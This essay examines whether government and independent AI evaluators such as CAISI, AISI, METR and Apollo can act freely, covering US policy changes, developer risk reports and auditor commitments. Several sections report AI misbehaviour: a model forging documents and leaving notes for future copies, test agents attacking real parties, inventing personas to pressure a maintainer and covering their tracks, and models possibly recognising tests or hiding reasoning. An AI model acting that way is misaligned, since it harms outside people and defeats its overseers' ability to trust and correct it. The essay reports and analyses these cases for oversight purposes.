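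Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head while continuing to run the larger agency. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to explain the turnover. His letter calls Fall's departure both a resignation and a White House ousting, while news reports call it a resignation. ABC News found in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

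Meanwhile, control was moving to the White House. Around April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

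That could be a real improvement for an institute that people in power had been ignoring. But the staff who judge whether a model is dangerous would then report to officials who have to defend the President's AI policy. An acting director who can lose the post at any time is badly placed to resist pressure from those officials, though a permanent director with a fixed term could resist some of it.

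### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a second route for testing American models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) puts the main decision in the hands of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The process has four steps:

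1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

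Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access. Politico published it on 22 May, and Trump put off signing. PPC Land, drawing on the consultant Craig McDonogh, attributes the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI. Trump himself said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Either way, the companies' interests helped to shorten the test.

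Thirty days, or about 21 working days, is still long by the standards of the field. It is roughly the most time any outside evaluator had reported getting before a release, and enough for most of AISI's thorough tests. The extra 60 days would have been more useful for letting the developer fix faults and the testers check the fixes. The words "up to" may matter more than the number, because the order sets a maximum for the government's access but no minimum. A developer could comply by handing over its model two days before release.

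The 30 days in the order run up to the model's release to other trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release that news reports often gave as the end point. The government would therefore see the model before banks and software companies did, but its access might end well before the developer finished the public version.

The NSA is worth involving because it knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian institute. But part of its job is to exploit flaws in foreign systems, so it may want to use a model that finds such flaws, even though the same model is a danger to American networks. The order does not specify how the director should weigh the danger against the model's usefulness to the agency, and because the benchmark is classified, few outsiders could tell how the director had done so.

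The government finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law. It obtained 132 pages that month, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

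### What officials told CAISI about publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, names Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the report.

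The government has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown, but members of both parties have treated it as real. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna asked for the specific justification for the instruction.

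CAISI published again, but about Chinese models, which it had been evaluating since 2025. The first two evaluations were NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) covers the last one before the reported pause. After the pause, CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and a joint study with AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

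| Chinese model | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption; censorship a possible risk |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tested April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier |
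| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks |

These reports contain useful technical work. In a simulated corporate attack that AISI also uses to test American models, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist some attacks better than other Chinese models, a finding that pure propaganda would probably have left out.

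But the reports are poor evidence of independence. The American government wants American models to look better than Chinese ones, and comparing cost and adoption, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, has more to do with trade than with safety. A finding against a foreign rival does CAISI no harm at home. Only a published finding against an American company would show that CAISI could resist its own government's wishes, and none has appeared since June on the NIST pages that list CAISI's news. In late November, the latest assessment shown there was still that of GLM-5.2.

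The Kimi K3 report also weakens the security argument for the pause. The order's benchmark for cyber abilities is classified, yet the government published the Kimi K3 report, which is entirely about cyber abilities. The report includes American models' scores for comparison, and some of its tests are private, so the government was willing to publish results while keeping the questions secret. An official could reply that a full report on an unreleased American model would show foreign spies which model was worth stealing. That would justify delaying the report until the model's release, but not withholding it afterwards.

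Even the work on China has unexplained gaps. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cites reporting that CAISI has left this out of its latest evaluations. The reason could be diplomatic, or CAISI may have had too few people to do the work.

Developers can disclose CAISI's findings in their system cards, but the cards have not made up for the missing reports. Transformer observed in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Without a published report from CAISI, the public cannot tell whether it found fewer vulnerabilities or the companies left out ones it reported.

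### Testing a company the government is fighting

In Anthropic's case, a reader has to ask whether the government might be too harsh, as well as whether it might be too lenient.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the designation in March on the grounds that it was retaliation for the company's speech, according to PPC Land. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models throughout the dispute.

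Both conflicts arose in a single case in June. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. Officials worried that users could bypass its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, a Wall Street Journal reporter said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic disabled the model after the government barred foreigners from using it, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic.

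CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between the President's advisers, in which the evaluations had little influence. The Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models.

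Because CAISI published nothing, neither Anthropic nor the public can tell whether the ban was a reasonable response to a serious fault or an extension of the quarrel. Publishing a summary of its tests would have strengthened the government's position if they had shown that Fable 5 was unusually easy to misuse, or helped Anthropic if they had shown that rival models had the same weakness.

The NSA's new role increases this risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that giving one director so much discretion was a "dangerous precedent" that the government could use against companies such as Anthropic. A director could label a disfavoured company's model "covered" using a threshold no outsider can check, or delay its early access for banks and other partners. The scheme is voluntary, but a company already in dispute with the Pentagon may not feel free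 to refuse. Anthropic welcomed the order as an important step, but it had good reasons to do so whatever it thought of the details.

### The case for political control, and against secrecy

Governments have a decent argument for keeping evaluations confidential. Weapons experts and intelligence agencies will share what they know only with people they trust to keep it secret. Publishing a cyber benchmark would also help an enemy work out which attacks the government can detect. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) concedes this point while criticising almost everything else about the order.

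There is also a democratic argument that ministers should be able to hear a warning and release a model anyway, or accept a risk that a cautious scientist would not. Delaying an important model could affect jobs, defence and relations with other countries, and voters did not elect the testers. The White House said it was not overseeing every new model because doing so would chill free speech and innovation. People may disagree with that judgement, but elected leaders are supposed to make judgements of that sort.

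The argument justifies government control over the decision, but not over which facts are reported. Voters can hold a president responsible for accepting a risk only if they know somebody reported it, so a government that suppresses the report can make the decision without answering for it.

Hickok objects that the order gives no one a way to find out. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role, and academics and smaller companies will not know where the threshold lies. Developers without security clearance may not learn how their own models scored. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where officials publish their criteria and courts can review the record. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American intelligence agency to certify the AI they buy.

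Hickok overstates one part of this, because the order does not repeal freedom of information law, and Protect Democracy obtained some records by suing. Congress can also question officials in closed session. But a lawsuit takes months and a closed session is not public, so neither can help a hospital that is choosing a model this week.

The federal road safety agency crashes vehicles with dummies inside and publishes the results, according to ABC News. AI testers can't safely publish every question, but as a compromise they could publish the version tested, the dates, the kinds of risk covered and an overall result. A developer would still object to a bad result, but it could not claim that the result revealed an exploit.

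### What protects accident investigators

Public bodies can have much stronger protection than AISI or CAISI without leaving government. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch sits inside the Department for Transport, which also promotes air travel. But aviation law forbids the branch to seek or take instructions from anyone about how it conducts an investigation, and requires it to publish a final report.

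The American equivalent, the National Transportation Safety Board, began inside the transportation department in 1967. Congress made it fully independent with a 1974 act because it believed the board could not properly judge the department's agencies and officials while belonging to the department. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can come from one party. The board must send its budget requests to Congress at the same time as it sends them to the White House, so a president who wants to cut its budget cannot hide what it asked for.

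| Body | Legal basis | Who chooses the leadership | Duty to publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Ministers' decision | The government | None |
| CAISI | Officials' decision | The administration | None |
| Air Accidents Investigation Branch | Aviation law | The Transport Secretary | Yes |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Act of Congress | The President, with the Senate's approval | Yes |

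Neither accident body can order an airline to change anything. Their recommendations are influential because they are public and because investigators can seize evidence and compel witnesses to testify. Publication of an AI institute's findings could therefore be guaranteed without making the institute a regulator, which both governments have been reluctant to create.

Accident investigators also offer companies some protection in return. They look for causes rather than blame, and American courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A developer might be more open with an institute if its customers' lawyers could not quote the institute's conclusions in court. But people harmed by the model would then have to prove their case from other evidence.

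Legal protection may not stop a determined government. By law, the President can dismiss a member of the American board only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, who sued. A statute for CAISI would have made it harder, but perhaps not impossible, to remove a director after four days. According to Transformer, some members of Congress would also like to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department because that department's main job is to promote growth. The Energy Department has its own supercomputers and more experience with national security, but it also has agreements with AI companies.

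A plane crash also happens in public, so everyone knows that a report is due, and a minister who blocked it would face questions from the victims' families. When an institute finds a fault in an unreleased model, the public doesn't know to expect a report. A duty to publish would work for AI only if the institute also had to announce each test, perhaps on the day the model came out, so that people would notice if a report was missing.

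## Checking what happens when an evaluator finds a problem

An evaluator's contracts show what it is free to say. A reader can see how it uses that freedom by looking at cases where it gave a developer unwelcome findings, and at what the developer did next.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming. It found more strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied, according to Fortune (2025). The model sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions, and in some tests it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

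Anthropic published the advice in the system card released with the finished model. It wrote there that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, which it blamed largely on the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some of the scenarios were plainly artificial. Anthropic still called the increase in this behaviour over its previous model highly concerning. It discovered that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that dealt with harmful instructions of this kind, and made several changes before the launch.

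This is the clearest public case of an outside evaluator telling a developer not to deploy a model, and Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had tested. But Anthropic had also found the problem itself, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo. It had no Apollo test results for the final model, and inferred from its own similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. That may have been true, but an evaluator that advises against deployment should get to test the revised model.

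### Faults the two institutes reported in 2025

AISI and CAISI reported weaknesses to OpenAI and Anthropic during 2025, and the companies described some of them that September. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and other software on a user's behalf. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic let both institutes attack its safeguards repeatedly, and said one finding led it to redesign part of them rather than only patch the fault.

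These were real faults, and fixing them made customers safer. But the companies heard about them privately, so the findings were easy to accept, and neither company reported delaying a product. Because the public account came from the developers, it mainly covered faults they had already dealt with.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its response to outside reviewers of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model, so OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it with further training. It then asked outsiders, including METR, to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their comments changed the final experiments. The company published which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. These explanations are more useful than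 a general assurance that the company listened, because readers can judge the reasons themselves.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews contain most of the public disagreement between evaluators and developers.

Anthropic's pilot report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging work in a way that led to catastrophe. The company told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)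 describes this exchange in an appendix.

METR accepted the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory carry out simple misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down, and that Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out the model noticing it was being tested. METR could not check everything it was told. It had permission to interview employees to see whether their answers matched the company's, but had done only one interview when it published.

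An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its points in the report itself, which is how a review ought to work. But the numbers would also fall if an evaluator softened its criticism. METR largely solved this problem in 2026 by publishing two versions of each of its next two reviews, one on the report it first received and one on the text as Anthropic planned to revise it, with an appendix on the differences. It recommends that readers use the original version.

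In March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible reasoning after a launch, but it could not have informed the decision to launch.

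METR's harshest criticism came in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's updated review took Anthropic's planned revisions into account but still made this last criticism.

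If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested the model could not do the research in question, and no public reports showed otherwise. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would have missed its finding that Anthropic's argument didn't work.

The October review was lighter. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method but affirmed that risk was low.

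In November METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This may be the most consequential of the five disagreements. The threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low, so agreeing that the risk is low doesn't settle whether the models had crossed it.

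Readers can do little to settle the matter themselves. METR based the review on its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

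METR had less freedom, and asked a narrower question, before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR (2026) tested the model over ten working days, without payment, and drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. So METR's strongest criticisms came when no launch depended on them. The reason may be innocent, since a careful critique of a company's whole argument takes longer than ten days. But a developer needs that critique before it decides whether to launch.

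### The British tests of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that AI agents working on a simulated hacking exercise had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents had taken 19 actions outside the test's scope across ten of those runs.

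| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

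The figures don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour for each model. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort. An agent also left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and published its account a week later, on 4 August. It openly acknowledged that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which was common practice, but had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It had also set some tasks up wrongly, so that going beyond the intended task appeared to the agent to be the only way to succeed. Some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the setup errors were only part of the explanation.

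Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that AISI should have had monitoring from the start. Apollo tests similar models and would suffer if governments restricted such work after an accident.

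The report is good but imperfect evidence of AISI's independence. AISI publicly named two companies whose cooperation it needs, on a matter that embarrassed both. But it had already contacted the affected parties, so the story might have come out anyway, and blaming the models could have drawn attention away from the institute's own mistakes. Blaming the test conditions would have suited the companies better. OpenAI's spokesperson stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic's called for stronger shared standards for test environments. AISI gave fair weight to both the models' behaviour and the test conditions, which counts in its favour.

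Both models were already in use, so there was no launch to delay. AISI responded by tightening its controls on internet access and introducing live monitoring. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the AISI incident and three others from the company's own cybersecurity testing partly to poor operational security. It also accepted that Anthropic's models had a problem with motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had been less candid in an earlier letter to Congress, which blamed misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company later walked that letter back, according to Mowshowitz.

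AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for AISI in a simulated setting to test the reassuring explanation that Mythos 5 had simply thought its victims were part of a simulation. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

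Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine affected runs out of 43. Both investigations also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they reached different conclusions about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. Improved training would be much better news for the developer, so an outside opinion is useful.

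Both AISI and Anthropic planned to have METR review their incidents. METR is an awkward choice for AISI, which helps to fund it. Even so, preparing for the review led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January, in which a Claude model had broken into a real system. Staff gathering records for METR in August found it in a set that their original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

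### Launches that did not wait for the testers

AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse. OpenAI released the model although AISI had not been able to verify that the final configuration of the safeguards was effective. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The final safeguards may have worked, but as with Apollo and Opus 4, the evaluator that found the problem did not confirm the fix before release.

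Developers sometimes cut short their own tests too. In a forum comment, Mahajan criticised Anthropic for releasing Claude Opus 5 without human trials to show how much the model helped people with chemical and biological work. Anthropic said it had not had time to run them. Opus 5 had scored about as well as Mythos 5 or better on nearly every automated test. Mahajan agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but thought the reasoning behind it was deeply flawed. METR had reached a similar verdict on the research section in May.

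| Finding | Who published it | What the developer changed | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo on early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Training | Early version not released; final version launched without Apollo's tests |
| AISI and CAISI on safeguards, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Repairs and some redesign | No reported delay |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–26 | METR | Parts of the reports | No reported delay |
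| AISI on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI | Anthropic's security and alignment practices | None; both already in use |

Nobody appears to have published a case of a developer postponing a launch because an outside evaluator told it to. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, but it did so on the government's orders, not an evaluator's. Some delays may have gone unannounced, but a company that held back a product on an outsider's advice would have good reason to mention it, just as Anthropic announced its own decision to hold back Claude Mythos. The lack of published cases therefore suggests that such delays are rare.

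### Whether anyone has lost access for criticism

No evaluator is publicly known to have lost access to a developer's models for criticising them. Several critics got more work. Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months after its advice on Opus 4. After its harsh review in May, METR received much deeper access to Anthropic. METR also reported in June that an OpenAI model cheated unusually often, and it returned to OpenAI that summer to investigate an incident. In October, METR reported that it and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

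The absence of known exclusions is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the risk is too small to worry an evaluator. Suppose evaluators have published ten reports that a developer disliked, each report carried a 10 per cent chance of exclusion, and outsiders hear about half of all exclusions. The chance that outsiders would know of no cases would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Even if each report carried a 25 per cent risk, that chance would still be 0.875¹⁰, or about 26 per cent.

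Half may be too high a guess. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that lost such a contract might not be free to explain what it had lost. A developer could also simply not invite an evaluator back. The evaluators with the most to lose may never publish criticism that would put their access at risk, in which case there would be no exclusion to record.

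Developers can also have legitimate reasons for withdrawing access, which makes punishment harder to identify. AISI let agents act on real people. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. A company that restricted either body's access after such an incident might be taking a reasonable precaution, punishing the evaluator, or both. It would be easier to tell which if the developer wrote down its security conditions before the evaluator reported anything, and applied them to friendlier evaluators too.

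### Credibility without constraint

Some critics think that outside evaluation does more harm than good, even when the evaluators are honest. They argue that finding a dangerous ability makes people safer only if somebody then has to act on it, and in most cases nobody has to. The developer can still tell ministers and customers that independent experts tested its model. This reassurance is more convincing when the evaluators are serious, so a good evaluator may lend the developer more false credibility than a bad one would.

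The critics also argue that a company developing something its own leaders consider potentially catastrophic should have to show that it is safe. Under voluntary testing, the company may proceed unless a small team with limited time shows that a particular model is dangerous. Non-specialists also tend to hear "tested" as "approved". Evaluation takes up money and talent that might otherwise go into campaigning for binding rules, and it gives politicians a reason to think that somebody is already handling the problem.

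Defenders reply that evaluators have found faults that companies then fixed, and that these findings have also informed governments. Ministers learned from AISI, rather than from a company, that an agent had tried to deceive a real person during a test. METR's president gave evidence to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. A law requiring testing would also need people who knew how to do it, and making an existing practice compulsory is easier than inventing one after a disaster.

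This is a good defence of evaluation, but it doesn't answer the complaint about credibility. A developer can fix a fault, inform a minister and still gain an undeserved reputation for safety. The important questions are whether binding rules would be more likely without the evaluators, and how much good their private findings do in the meantime.

An invented example shows how the answer depends on both. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident if nobody outside tests it, 7 per cent with voluntary testing, and 2 per cent under strict rules. Without evaluators, the chance of getting strict rules is 50 per cent, so the average risk is

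0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

With evaluators, the average risk is also 6 per cent if the chance of strict rules falls from 50 to 20 per cent, since 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 7% = 6%. Voluntary testing would therefore do net harm only if it reduced the chance of strict rules by more than 30 percentage points, which seems a large effect for a few small organisations to have. But if voluntary testing lowered the risk without strict rules only from 10 to 9 per cent, a fall in the chance of rules from 50 to about 43 per cent would cancel the benefit.

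The critics therefore have a stronger case against superficial testing than against testing that finds serious faults. Their claim about politics is hard to test. British testing is still voluntary, but the AI minister has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), and AISI's own findings have made the question of legislation more urgent. An evaluator can weaken the critics' complaint by stating prominently what its test could not establish and by objecting publicly when a developer exaggerates the results.

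### Patterns that would point to capture

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk in all five reviews. A captured evaluator would nearly always agree, but an honest one would often agree too if the risk from current models is low. If an honest evaluator would agree 90 per cent of the time, the probability of it agreeing in all five reviews is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A reader who began with even odds of capture would therefore raise the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.59), or about 63 per cent.

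METR's criticisms of the reasoning are better evidence, and they suggest that it is independent, because a captured reviewer would have little reason to announce that a client's report failed to support its conclusion, or to point out a miscounted survey answer. Disagreements can also be rare for reasons other than capture. The developer may have fixed its mistakes before publication, as Anthropic did in response to many of METR's early objections, or only the more careful developers may invite reviewers.

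Findings that closely match the developer's own can be another warning sign, because the evaluator may be repeating what the company told it or looking only where the company has already looked. But two competent teams should both notice a serious fault, as Apollo and Anthropic did with the early version of Opus 4, and they can make the same honest mistake because they share methods and training. Problems that the evaluator found and the developer had missed are more informative. By that standard, METR's attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are more impressive than its agreement about the level of risk.

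Readers should also be suspicious of praise that goes further than the published evidence. In its 2025 review, METR judged that Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance and that publishing the missing details would have brought little or no benefit. METR had seen the details and may well have been right, but a captured evaluator could have made the same claim. Some evaluators may also praise a company's openness to encourage other companies to follow its example. Praise is easier to trust when it is about something specific that readers can check, such as a correction the company made after being questioned.

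The same caution applies when evaluators praise themselves. In a report on agents it had let onto the internet without live monitoring, AISI called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". That may be true, but AISI's willingness to publish the rest of the report is better evidence for it than the claim itself.

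## Writing independence into contracts, standards and law

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Evaluators have so far negotiated their terms separately for each job, so these companies' contracts could become a template for the rest of the industry.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

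1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports

The accord does not define "independent". Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also leaves open who is qualified to do the work and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The words "auditor or evaluator" also allow a company to only have its model tested, without an audit of its conduct.

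On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed dates. SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in xAI's place. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "independent" no longer appears, which may only be shorthand, but a company that wanted to hire a friendly firm could cite the omission.

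The order of the deadlines is a bigger problem. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of December, each company must have an auditor, an internal team and a timetable for its technical controls. It then has until 31 January to set minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to convene its independent board committee by the same day. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and before the independent directors have met. Managers will probably choose the auditor and agree the scope of its work, which is the arrangement Congress ended for listed companies' accounts after Enron. A company could avoid this by signing a short first contract and letting the board committee confirm or replace the auditor in January.

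The word "hire" suggests that the companies will also pay. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the published terms don't require anyone to make them public. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no means of enforcement has been announced either; "morally binding" is Trump's phrase. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may write the standards their own auditors apply.

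Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its text says Congress or regulators might eventually turn it into binding rules. Even without such rules, anyone can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a listed company that misled investors about the answer could face a lawsuit.

### Which auditors the companies have named

Anthropic has named the most outside organizations. In its October announcement, it said it was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The company mentioned the accord but did not say which of these organizations, if any, would be its auditor under the accord. None of the other five companies appears to have named an auditor by early December.

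METR has the best terms of the three, as far as outsiders can tell. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), it has six people at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact, and it heavily redacted the study that METR published in November.

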